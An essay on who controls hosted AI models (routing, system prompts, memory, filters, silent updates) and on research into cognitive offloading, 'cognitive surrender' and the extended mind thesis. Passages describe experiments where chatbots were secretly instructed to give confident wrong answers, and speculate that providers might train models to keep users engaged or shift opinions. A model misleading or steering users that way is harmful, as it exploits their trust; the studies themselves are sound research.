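# Who controls thinking that is delegated to a hosted AI model

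## How hosted models work and what people delegate to them

A hosted AI model is a program that answers questions, writes text and carries out tasks. It runs on a company's computers, and the person using it sees only a chat window or another program's screen. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all work this way. A model's weights, billions of numbers learned from a very large body of text, determine how it responds. Only the company that runs the model, its provider, can change those weights or the many settings around them.

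On September 29, 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent Alphabet, said that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives that as a monthly count. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and they can't be added together because they cover different periods and many people must be counted in both. Either figure alone would mean that at least a billion people use hosted models.

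### The path of one message

If a nurse asks a chat app whether to take a hospital job in Denver, the answer starts to appear within seconds. Roughly eight steps come between the question and the answer, though providers order them differently and seldom publish the full sequence.

The service first checks which plan she is on and how much of her allowance she has used. The provider sets the plans and limits, and she can usually look them up. The plan also affects which model she gets. ChatGPT, for example, has kept much of its menu of models for paying users. Most people don't pay. When OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users, it counted over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one user in eighteen.

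The next step is routing, the provider's automatic choice of which model will answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes to its models, describe several routing rules. In March 2026, the company made a smaller model the fallback for paying users who had used up their allowance of a stronger one. In 2025, it began sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to a different model from the one the user had been talking to. If the nurse had added that she couldn't stop crying, another model might have answered her. She could have found out by asking, since OpenAI said that ChatGPT would name the active model, but a user with no reason to ask would probably never know.

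The provider then places its own text, the system prompt, in front of hers. This prompt sets the model's tone, its limits and the tools it may use. In January 2026 OpenAI changed the system prompt behind ChatGPT's default personality to make it more conversational. The company's announcement described the effect it wanted but did not include the new wording. Users can pick a tone from a menu and add their own instructions. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior rank the user's instructions below the developer's, and the developer's below the system's. Above all of these is a set of root rules that no conversation can override.

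Many services also insert stored memory, or notes saved from earlier conversations, such as that she has two children or disliked her last manager. She can generally read and delete these notes, but the provider decides what the service saves. OpenAI adjusted this for one of its models in April 2025, and the change took up part of one sentence in the log.

An input filter, often a smaller model trained to spot misuse, scans the incoming text and can block or flag it. The provider chooses what triggers the filter and how easily. The nurse sees at most that a request has failed, and she can't easily tell whether the filter has become stricter or the model more cautious.

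The software then splits the whole text, including the system prompt and notes, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Only now does it use the model's weights, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many current models generate a long stretch of reasoning before the answer, and the provider sets how long that reasoning tends to be. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened it for two of ChatGPT's settings and, by mistake, for a third called Extended, which people choose when they want more thorough work. OpenAI restored Extended on February 4, so its users got less reasoning than before for twenty-five days. A provider can also replace a model's weights without changing its name.

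An output filter scans the answer before or while it appears on the screen. Here too, the user sees only the result, such as an answer that stops partway. The provider can also act on statistics about flagged content. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model that was less than a week old after its monitoring tools detected a rise in flagged content.

Finally, the service logs the exchange, and the provider can analyze the log without a person reading it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a project in which Claude read about 250,000 conversations for each of three outside research groups and answered a fixed list of questions about each conversation. The groups received only aggregated results, and the conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers. OpenAI runs automatic classifiers over users' messages to compile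 its usage statistics, leaving out people who have opted out of training (OpenAI, 2026). So the nurse may be able to opt out of some uses of the log, but she can't see what an analysis drew from her conversation. Logging practices may be starting to change. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a product called Private Intelligence, which *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) describes as safety review that works without storing content.

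*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses "configuration" to mean everything along this path that can affect an answer, including the hardware. Outsiders can't observe the configuration directly, so they have to infer it from the answers, any technical data the provider attaches to them, and public documentation. Two people who use the same model name on the same afternoon may reach different configurations because they live in different countries or because one of them is in a trial of a new version. Most configuration changes are ordinary maintenance, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that they need not involve deception or negligence.

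### Four ways to reach a model

The nurse was using a chat app, where the provider controls nearly every step. Software developers mostly use a programming interface (API) instead, which lets their own program send text to the model and get the answer back. People often use hosted models this way, inside a shop's help page or an email program, without knowing whose models they are. Rijo reports that Google's API handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the autumn of 2026, 40% more than three months before.

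An API user picks a model by name. The provider updates some names to point to newer versions, while a pinned version has a dated name that the provider says will keep pointing to the same model. A provider can also retire a model from its app but keep it in the API. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but left the API unchanged, so developers could still use models that ChatGPT users had lost.

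It is less clear how much a pinned name guarantees. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of the identifier that OpenAI attaches to its answers, across six model names and two months, and found that none of the names, including dated ones, pointed to a stable configuration. A configuration includes the serving software and hardware as well as the weights, so the identifier can change without the answers changing noticeably, but the developer is still relying on a promise that is hard to check.

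Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, for teams that wanted to run and customize a model on their own machines or with a hosting company. A user who rents a bare server and installs the weights there controls almost the whole setup, though the server's owner can still switch the machine off. A hosting company that sells ready-made access to the model is a provider like any other. It may serve a modified or compressed copy under the original name, which Ristea and Mavroudis list among the ways a name can mislead. A local model runs on hardware that the user controls, and no one else can change it remotely.

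Who can alter each step depends on the route:

| Step | Chat app | API, pinned version | Open-weight model, rented bare server | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | provider | provider | server's owner | none needed |
| Choice of model | provider, with a menu for some users | developer, from the provider's list | user | user |
| System prompt | provider | developer, below the provider's root rules | user | user |
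| Stored memory | provider; user can delete notes | developer | user | user |
| Filters | provider | provider and developer | user | user |
| Weights | provider | provider, which promises not to | user | user |
| Log | provider | provider and developer | user, on the owner's disks | user |

### From storing facts to delegating judgment

Psychologists call the human side of this delegation "cognitive offloading". Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that changes the information processing a task requires, so as to "reduce cognitive demand". They give the examples of tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. In writing about AI, the term usually has the narrower meaning of using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires.

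Older tools took over fairly specific parts of that work. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* that search engines offload memory and calculators offload computation, whereas generative AI can also take on reasoning, synthesis, evaluation and creative work. *When Thinking Is Outsourced*, a study of Chinese university students, similarly distinguishes externalizing, such as writing an appointment in a calendar, from delegating, such as having another agent solve the problem.

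The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest, since a calculator also carries out steps that a person would otherwise have to work through. For the question of control, it seems to matter more whether the task has an answer that doesn't depend on who made the tool. Any two working calculators give 391 for 17 times 23, but two good models may well give different advice about the job in Denver, and both answers may be defensible. The provider's choices about tone, cautions and which considerations come first can therefore affect the advice without producing anything a user could identify as an error.

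People also delegate to different degrees. The nurse might ask what she has forgotten to consider and then weigh it herself, or she might ask for a decision and follow it. Zhu and colleagues call the first autonomous offloading and the second dependent offloading. They suggest that repeated dependent offloading leads people to hand over the governance of their thinking (deciding what information matters, how to weigh evidence, and what to conclude) as well as its execution. Their evidence is a survey of 589 students and young professionals, which can show that the two are correlated but not that one causes the other.

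It is hard to tell from the published figures how much current use is delegation of this deeper sort. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) names practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of ChatGPT. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that in an earlier study by OpenAI and the US National Bureau of Economic Research, those three made up nearly 78% of use, and about 70% of traffic was unrelated to work. OpenAI also sorts messages into "asking", "doing" (having ChatGPT produce or perform something) and "expressing", and finds that people are more than twice as likely to use it for doing at work as elsewhere. But "asking" includes both requests for information and requests for advice on a decision, so looking up a train time and deciding whether to leave a husband would be counted together.

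Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) makes a narrower count. Researchers took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, reduced it to about 639,000 from distinct users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their own personal lives. About 6% of the conversations were of this kind. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Some people said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. The 6% is rough, because a classifier sorted the conversations and Claude's users are not typical of the public. It excludes requests for general opinions and would also exclude most of the small judgments people delegate at work, such as which draft is better or whether an argument holds up. Even if only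 one in a hundred of OpenAI's weekly users asked one such question each week, that would be 12 million personal decisions a week.

Zhu and colleagues write of people ceding authority to AI, but this leaves out the provider. A notebook's maker has no say in what its owner writes in it, whereas the nurse's AI provider chose which model answered her, what instructions preceded her question and how long the model worked on it. The provider may change those choices without her knowing. Who decides how this delegated thinking is done, and by what right?

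## When reliance becomes dependence

A person uses a model when she asks it something, and she relies on it when she acts on the answer without redoing the work. Almost everyone relies on calculators this way, and few people worry about it. Someone depends on a model if losing it would leave her worse off than if she had never used it, or unable to do what she now has to do. Dependence doesn't require heavy use, so a man who opens a chat app once a year to do his taxes may depend on it more than a programmer who has one open all day.

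Psychologists often measure a different kind of dependence. Zhu and colleagues describe AI dependency as a syndrome close to addiction, with craving and loss of control. Chang (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale*, surveyed 1,123 Chinese college students and found that those who handed more work to AI also reported more dependence on it and less monitoring of their own thinking. These self-reports show how people see their own habits, but finding out what people can do without the tool requires taking it away and testing them.

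### What a person loses when the tool goes

Suppose a researcher could test the same person three times on the same kind of task. Let A be the person's unaided performance before adopting a tool, B their performance with the tool, and C their unaided performance after using it for some time. The benefit of the tool is B − A, the loss of skill is A − C, and the drop in performance when the tool is taken away is B − C. The drop is the sum of the other two: B − C = (B − A) + (A − C).

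A hypothetical caseworker at a housing charity writes appeal letters for tenants facing eviction. Using a hosted model raises her output from 6 usable letters a day to 15. After a year the model service closes and she goes back to writing alone. The table shows three possible outcomes. All numbers are illustrative.

| After a year of use | A | B | C | Benefit (B − A) | Loss of skill (A − C) | Drop on withdrawal (B − C) |
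|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her skill is unchanged | 6 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Her skill has faded | 6 | 15 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| She has learned from the model's drafts | 6 | 15 | 8 | 9 | −2 | 7 |

In the top row, her output falls by 60% even though she writes as well as she ever did. A large drop after the tool is withdrawn can therefore happen without any loss of skill, and may only mean that the tool was useful.

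She may still be dependent on the model in that row. Suppose the charity saw her writing 15 letters a day with the model and gave her the cases of two colleagues who had left. Without the model she writes 6, so nine tenants a day go without a letter. This dependence comes from her larger workload rather than any loss of ability, so a test of her skill would not detect it.

A is also an imperfect baseline, because people change over a year anyway. Without the model, the caseworker might have worked her way up to 8 letters a day. The definition of dependence compares C with what she would have managed by then had she never used the tool. Nobody can observe that for a single person, but a randomized experiment can estimate it from a control group that never gets the tool. The "loss" in such an experiment can include ability people didn't gain because they missed practice, as well as ability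 they once had.

### Unaided work after a few minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first trial, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions in advance, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Wrong answers carried no penalty, and participants could skip problems.

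On those three problems, the people who had been given the assistant solved 57%, against 74% in the control group, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is usually considered small to medium. They also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%. But the researchers point out a flaw in the trial. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and participants with the assistant could solve that many without understanding fractions, so the rule removed the weakest members of the control group but kept most of those in the AI group.

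The second trial screened people with a short pretest instead. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same point. Among the 585 people analyzed, the gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77% (d = −0.20). The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily have been chance. A third trial used practice reading questions for the SAT, the American college admissions test. The AI group solved 76% against the control group's 89% (d = −0.42) and skipped 8% against 1%.

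Unaided performance was lower in all three trials, while the evidence on persistence is less consistent. The second and third trials support a causal claim because the researchers assigned people at random, but it is less clear what the AI caused. Each session took about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, which is too little time for people to forget how to subtract fractions. The gap may partly reflect practice, since the control group had just worked through eleven or twelve fraction problems, while many people in the AI group had practiced on few or none. Irritation may also explain part of it, since losing an AI that answers every question is more annoying than losing three solutions one has already read.

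Liu, Christian and colleagues propose that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, so that working alone feels harder. Each delegated task would then make the next one more tempting to delegate. They didn't test this mechanism, and they leave open whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up with daily use.

People in the second trial reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly wanted answers went on to solve 65% of the test problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused the lower score. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it, solved 89%. Those 37 people had worked in nearly the same conditions as the control group and still beat it by 12 points. They were probably more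 able or more determined to begin with, in ways that three easy pretest problems didn't reveal. Similar differences could have lowered the score of the group that wanted answers.

A different team dealt with this by assigning the manner of use. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, built on Zhu and colleagues' distinction between dependent and autonomous offloading. They randomized 900 Chinese-speaking students and early-career workers to three ways of writing an argumentative essay, about banning private cars from city centers or moving to a four-day week:

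- The dependent group had instructions to let the AI write the arguments and paragraphs and to adopt them with minimal changes.
- The autonomous group couldn't open the AI panel until they had submitted a position and an outline. They then had to note at least one disagreement with the model and write the final text in their own words.
- The control group wrote without AI.

Fifteen to twenty minutes later, everyone wrote an essay on the other topic without AI. Two raters who didn't know which group each writer was in scored the reasoning from 1 to 7. The dependent group scored 0.38 points below the control group (d = −0.28). The autonomous group scored 0.21 points above it, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Writing first seems to have protected people's reasoning without clearly improving it.

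Everyone had also written a short unaided essay at the start, so this experiment comes close to giving both A and C. Compared with that first essay, scores fell by 0.49 points in the dependent group and 0.02 in the control group, and rose by 0.17 in the autonomous group.

The obvious objection is that the control group had just spent 15 minutes warming up on the same kind of essay. Liu, Guo and colleagues reply that warming up alone should have lifted the control group above the autonomous group, which had worked with AI, and it didn't. They accept that their design can't rule out the objection. They did not preregister the study, and the main analysis covers 659 of the 900 people. It leaves out 69 members of the control group whose essays looked AI-written to the research team, but the result held when they were included. The instructions also describe two extremes, and most people work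 somewhere between them. The researchers avoid the word "de-skilling" for a difference they measured within one sitting.

### Weeks, terms and years

Zhu and colleagues followed people for longer, but only with questionnaires, which respondents answered three times, two weeks apart. People who scored higher on dependent offloading in the first survey were more likely to report in the second that they let AI decide things like which information matters (a standardized coefficient of 0.35). People who reported this tended to rate their own independent judgment lower in the third (−0.29). Autonomous offloading had no clear link to letting AI decide. The two kinds of offloading were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), so the same person may well do both.

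The researchers didn't measure judgment at the start, so these correlations may arise because people who already doubt their own judgment delegate more of it to AI. A respondent who says she could manage without AI is guessing at C.

Both ways of using AI had the same correlation, 0.22, with the immediate benefit that people reported in the surveys. This result matters more for the question of control, because users see the benefit every day but may go months without seeing any harm. If the two ways feel equally productive, a user can't tell from daily experience whether hers is harming her.

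The best longer-term evidence comes from mathematics teaching. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on an interactive graph, which were much harder to hand over. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In a separate set of placement tests, a similar but smaller fall appeared only when students were unsupervised.

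They then looked at supervised tests of whether students had retained the material, where AI couldn't help. The odds of a correct answer on a word problem, again relative to graph problems, fell by 25%. If 60% of students would once have answered correctly, that would lower the figure to about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, since it rests on 6,698 answers and the confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

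The study was observational, and the researchers could not see who was using AI. Weaker reading, or something else that affected only word problems, might also have lowered retention, though that would not easily explain why students sped up only when unsupervised. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that sells ALEKS. The result fits an earlier randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues, which the paper summarizes. About 1,000 students practiced mathematics over a semester, and those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better while they had it and 17% worse on an exam without it.

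The students in these studies were supposed to be learning, so a low C defeats the purpose of the exercise. An experienced caseworker has already learned to write letters, and her skill may fade more slowly, or not at all. There is less evidence on experienced workers. A diary study has followed workers who gave up AI for four days, but all the experiments above tested people on tasks the researchers had set.

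In interviews for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described periods when they had stopped evaluating what the AI produced and then relied on it more. One student, unable to work out a problem alone, resolved it by turning to a new model, which explained concisely why the earlier answer was wrong. Another spoke of shame at relying on AI "rather than my own knowledge". These few accounts can't show how common the pattern is, but they fit the self-reinforcing mechanism that Liu, Christian and colleagues proposed.

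### Cognitive surrender

Losing a skill to a tool only harms a person once the tool is gone. She can also do worse while she still has the tool, if it is wrong and she follows its advice.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. The experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind but a little checking exposes it. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult ChatGPT in a panel beside the question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation either way.

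In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People who had it got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

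A 30-second limit in the second experiment lowered scores overall but didn't remove the gap between puzzles with right and wrong advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they had asked for, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback.

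Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person strategically delegates a task but keeps thinking. Their definition of offloading is narrower than the usual one and closer to what Zhu and colleagues call autonomous offloading.

The experiments show that wrong advice causes wrong answers, since the puzzles that came with wrong advice were chosen at random. They are weaker evidence about how people were thinking. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, so a participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count the same as one who copied the answer without reading. Participants who trusted AI more followed bad advice more often, and those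 who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence generally followed it less, but these findings are correlational. The experiments also did not test whether people had lost any skill. Each was a single session, and none ended with a test of what people could do without the chatbot.

### When it makes sense to defer

Shaw and Nave also write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their figures support this more than one might expect. If the chatbot in the first experiment was right about half the time, people with access to it averaged roughly 51% on the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone.

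If people go on treating the assistant's advice as they did in the experiment, access to it lowers their average score only when it gets fewer than about 36% of puzzles right. Their average score is 31.5 + 39.5p, where p is the share of puzzles the assistant gets right, and this equals the unaided score of 45.8 when p is about 0.36. Current models get far more than 36% of such puzzles right when nobody has instructed them to fail.

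If a system is right more often than I am on some kind of question, and I can't easily tell which of its answers are wrong, I'll be right more often by following it than by following my own judgment. People already reason this way about doctors and maps. In an interview published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave agreed that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it", though he added that people may lose skills and autonomy over time.

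Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out this defense. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and used a model that nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In another experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. The researchers argue that because the advice was bad, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

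Trusting the model was not necessarily unreasonable, because the participants had no particular reason to think it was hopeless on film costumes. GPT-5.5 and two other newer models were frequently right on all but the hardest question when the researchers tested them. The effect of paying for accuracy counts more heavily against the participants. When a correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right, although its advice was no better than before. So at least some of the deference had been a matter of convenience.

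The argument for deferring to a model also depends on its track record with each kind of question, but trust tends to spread from one kind to another. In the same interview, Shaw describes how someone might come to trust a model because it is excellent at writing code, then trust it on questions about mental health, where its accuracy may be quite different.

Even where the system is more accurate, the argument compares B with A on the assumption that B will last. Suppose the caseworker is without her model on a fraction r of her working days. Her average output is then (1 − r)B + rC, which is higher than A as long as r is less than (B − A)/(B − C), the benefit divided by the drop on withdrawal. In the row of the table where her skill has faded, this threshold is 9/11, so she would have done better never to start using the model only if it were missing on more than four days in five. By this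 calculation, a modest loss of skill is a weak reason to avoid a useful tool.

But the calculation wrongly treats all days as alike. If the model is unavailable on the day before a court deadline, the extra letters she wrote last month don't help the tenant. More generally, deferring is rational over time only if the system stays accurate and available and keeps serving the user's own aims.

A model's accuracy can change without the user's knowledge, as may have happened in January 2026 to the ChatGPT users who got shortened reasoning for twenty-five days. Someone who has stopped checking answers is unlikely to notice. Liu, Guo and colleagues pinned one version of Alibaba's Qwen model for their experiment and logged every prompt and response, because the provider might update the model without notice. Hardly any ordinary users can pin a version, and few would think to keep a log.

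Availability matters most to people whose workload has grown to match what they can do with the tool. The caseworker who has taken on two colleagues' cases needs the service to stay available even if she hasn't lost any skill, and she has no say in whether it does.

The condition about aims is the hardest to check. Whether the nurse should take the job in Denver depends on what she wants from her life. A provider might train its model to keep users talking or to avoid complaints, and the advice could still sound sensible. Experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that a model can also shift people's opinions. If the advice shifted hers, her later satisfaction with the decision would be poor evidence that it had served her.

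A patient who defers to her doctor relies on the same three conditions. But she can usually get a second opinion, and nobody can replace her doctor overnight with someone who has the same name and face. With a hosted model, the provider largely determines whether the conditions continue to hold.

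## Whether a hosted model can be part of a person's mind

Some philosophers hold that a tool can become part of the mind of the person who relies on it. The best-known statement of this idea, the extended mind thesis, is *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). A footnote explains that the two are listed "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", which puts Clark first. If the thesis is true of hosted models, a provider that updates a model may be altering its users' minds.

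### Otto's notebook

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too. Inga presumably believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her. Saying that Otto only believes that the notebook contains the address would add a step to every explanation of what he does, and nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory.

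They also imagine a twin of Otto whose body and brain are identical to his, but whose notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street. The twin believes the museum is on 51st Street and goes there. The two men have different beliefs, and the only present difference between them is in their notebooks.

The general rule behind this is the parity principle. If part of the world functions as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players take about a second to rotate a falling shape by 90 degrees in their imagination, but only about 0.3 seconds to choose and press a button that rotates it on the screen. They often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, so on this view the rotation on the screen is part of their thinking. A hosted model might extend a mind through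 a process, as in Tetris, or through a belief, as in Otto's case, because it can both carry out reasoning and store information.

Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers describe four features of Otto's:

- **Constancy:** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it has relevant information.
- **Access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he reads there without questioning it.
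- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers leave open whether past endorsement is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs subliminally, but they consider the other three conditions crucial. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of them for anyone who wasn't "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting", a description that now fits many people.

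### Testing a hosted model against the conditions

The nurse who asks a model once about a job in Denver doesn't meet the constancy condition, but the caseworker who writes every appeal letter with a model does, at least for letters. Clark and Chalmers allow for this kind of specialization, and suggest that a waiter at someone's favorite restaurant might hold that person's beliefs about their favorite meals.

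Access is a little harder. The caseworker needs a connection and some of her allowance, and she has to type a question and wait a few seconds. But Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, and Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep, so occasional gaps don't matter. A service that works on most days probably meets the condition.

Many people also seem to endorse a model's answers automatically. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, and it comes close to what the extended mind thesis requires. Under that thesis, the model is not part of a user's mind if she carefully checks each answer.

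Past endorsement is the hardest condition for a hosted model to meet. Otto wrote his entries himself, but the user has never seen a new answer from a model. The answer doesn't exist before she asks, and because the software picks words by probability, the same question may get different answers on Monday and Tuesday. It is therefore hard to say what she would already believe if the model were part of her mind. Dropping the condition doesn't help much, because she would then believe whatever the model would tell her on subjects she has never thought about, a problem that critics of the thesis call "cognitive bloat".

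Saved notes come closer to meeting the four conditions. If the caseworker tells the service to remember that a tenant's hearing is on March 12, and relies on that note as Otto relies on his notebook, the note may meet all four. A note that the service wrote on its own, and that she has never read, meets fewer.

A different test may suit drafting and reasoning better. *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (Carter and Palermos, 2016) proposes that a device is part of a cognitive process when it and the person continuously affect each other through feedback loops. A shopping list fails because the information flows only one way. Pen and paper pass when someone works through a hard calculation with them. A model would plausibly pass if the caseworker writes a paragraph, reads the model's revision, rethinks her argument and sends it back. If she asks for a letter and posts it unread, there is no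 loop. This test therefore favors a person who argues with the model over one who copies its output, the reverse of the automatic endorsement test.

### Systems that help form an intention

Otto's notebook doesn't produce anything by itself, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) argue in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* that conditions designed for passive objects are not enough for software that generates text. Their first example is someone at a conference who starts to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing is "too..." but can't find the next word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it. The speaker already held the opinion but needed help to put it into words.

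Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the word "midtention", which Barandiaran and another co-author had introduced earlier, for cases in which a generative system can play the colleague's part. The system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, and she keeps some sense of being the author of the result. Most chatbot use doesn't qualify, because asking for a complete answer and receiving one is closer to conversation. Midtention happens when the system supplies the next few words while the person is still working out what she means. Programmers who use code completion already work partly in this way. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also rank systems by how much context they draw on, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read. Saved notes move a hosted model part of the way up this scale.

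A user may accept a suggestion because it is what she was about to write, or out of trust, laziness or fear that her own standards are lower than the system's. It isn't obvious that she could tell which. Otto can check an address in his notebook against a street map, but a writer halfway through a sentence has nothing to check the suggested word against, because she hadn't yet settled on her own. If a provider changed which words the system tends to suggest, she might still feel that the writing was hers, so that feeling would be poor evidence that nothing had changed.

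Clark still accepts that a person's mind can extend into outside tools. In his comment *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he describes building hybrid thinking systems as part of basic human nature and suggests that recognizing this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. In an interview that Downes quotes, he says he expects people to get used to extending their minds with more personalized AI. On this view, outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. According to New Scientist, Clark doesn't regard such extension as good or bad in itself, but worries that relying on generative AI and other online services leaves people vulnerable if the services become unavailable. Users are also vulnerable if a provider changes its service.

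### A notebook that someone else keeps

Suppose Otto rents his notebook from a printer, who collects it every evening and returns it before breakfast. Under their agreement, the printer may replace any page. One morning the notebook lists the wrong address for the museum, on 51st Street. Otto doesn't question it and walks there.

If the entry was Otto's belief, the printer changed that belief while Otto slept, without touching him. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes what he would find in a notebook that someone has tampered with, and they give no definite answer. The case of the twin suggests that he does, because what the twin believes depends on what is in his notebook. The criterion of past endorsement suggests that he doesn't, because he never accepted the new address. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink say that an intruder who alters the address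 at night seems to have changed one of Otto's beliefs.

Unlike the intruder, the printer has a kind of permission and usually means well. If the museum moved to Queens, Otto would probably want the printer to correct the page. But the same agreement allows the printer to rewrite a page where Otto noted that he found last year's exhibition dull.

Otto's notebook is most like a hosted model's saved notes. Changing the model's weights or system prompt is more like replacing an assistant who writes a new page whenever Otto asks a question. The existing pages stay the same, so Otto couldn't discover the change by rereading them.

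A strong argument against some model updates follows from cases like this:

1. Whatever meets the conditions is part of a person's mind.
2. For some users, a hosted model meets them.
3. Altering part of someone's mind without her consent is a wrong of the same kind as interfering with her brain.

Providers do change models without telling users, so if all three premises are true, some updates are wrongs of this kind. Clark and Chalmers come close to the third premise when they suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes be morally equivalent to interfering with the person. Vold and Hernández-Orallo, whom Clowes and colleagues quote, go further and hold that the manufacturer of an AI system that extends someone's mind may not update it, discontinue it or access its data without informed consent.

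Users have usually accepted terms of service that allow updates, but if a model really is part of someone's mind, that general consent doesn't seem to be enough. A patient who signs a form letting her surgeon make improvements from time to time hasn't given informed consent to any particular operation.

### Causing, constituting and extracting

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the first premise. They argue that something can be closely coupled to a thinking person, and affect what she thinks, without being part of her thinking. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Oliveira (2025) reports in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* that Clark replies that nobody claims coupling makes an object cognitive. Defenders of the thesis add that a single neuron isn't cognitive by itself either, and that neurons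 and notebooks count as part of thinking only because of their role in a larger system.

This answers the pencil objection but leaves a dispute about which roles are enough. Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition must involve content that has meaning in its own right, whereas the ink in a notebook has meaning only because of how people use it. A hosted model seems to fail this test too. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, who are more sympathetic to extended cognition, say that generative AI has only derived purpose, which comes from the people who produced its training data and shaped its behavior. A philosopher who thinks only the role matters won't accept Adams and Aizawa's test. It is hard to see what experiment could settle the question, since both sides predict the same behavior from Otto, that he will walk to 53rd Street.

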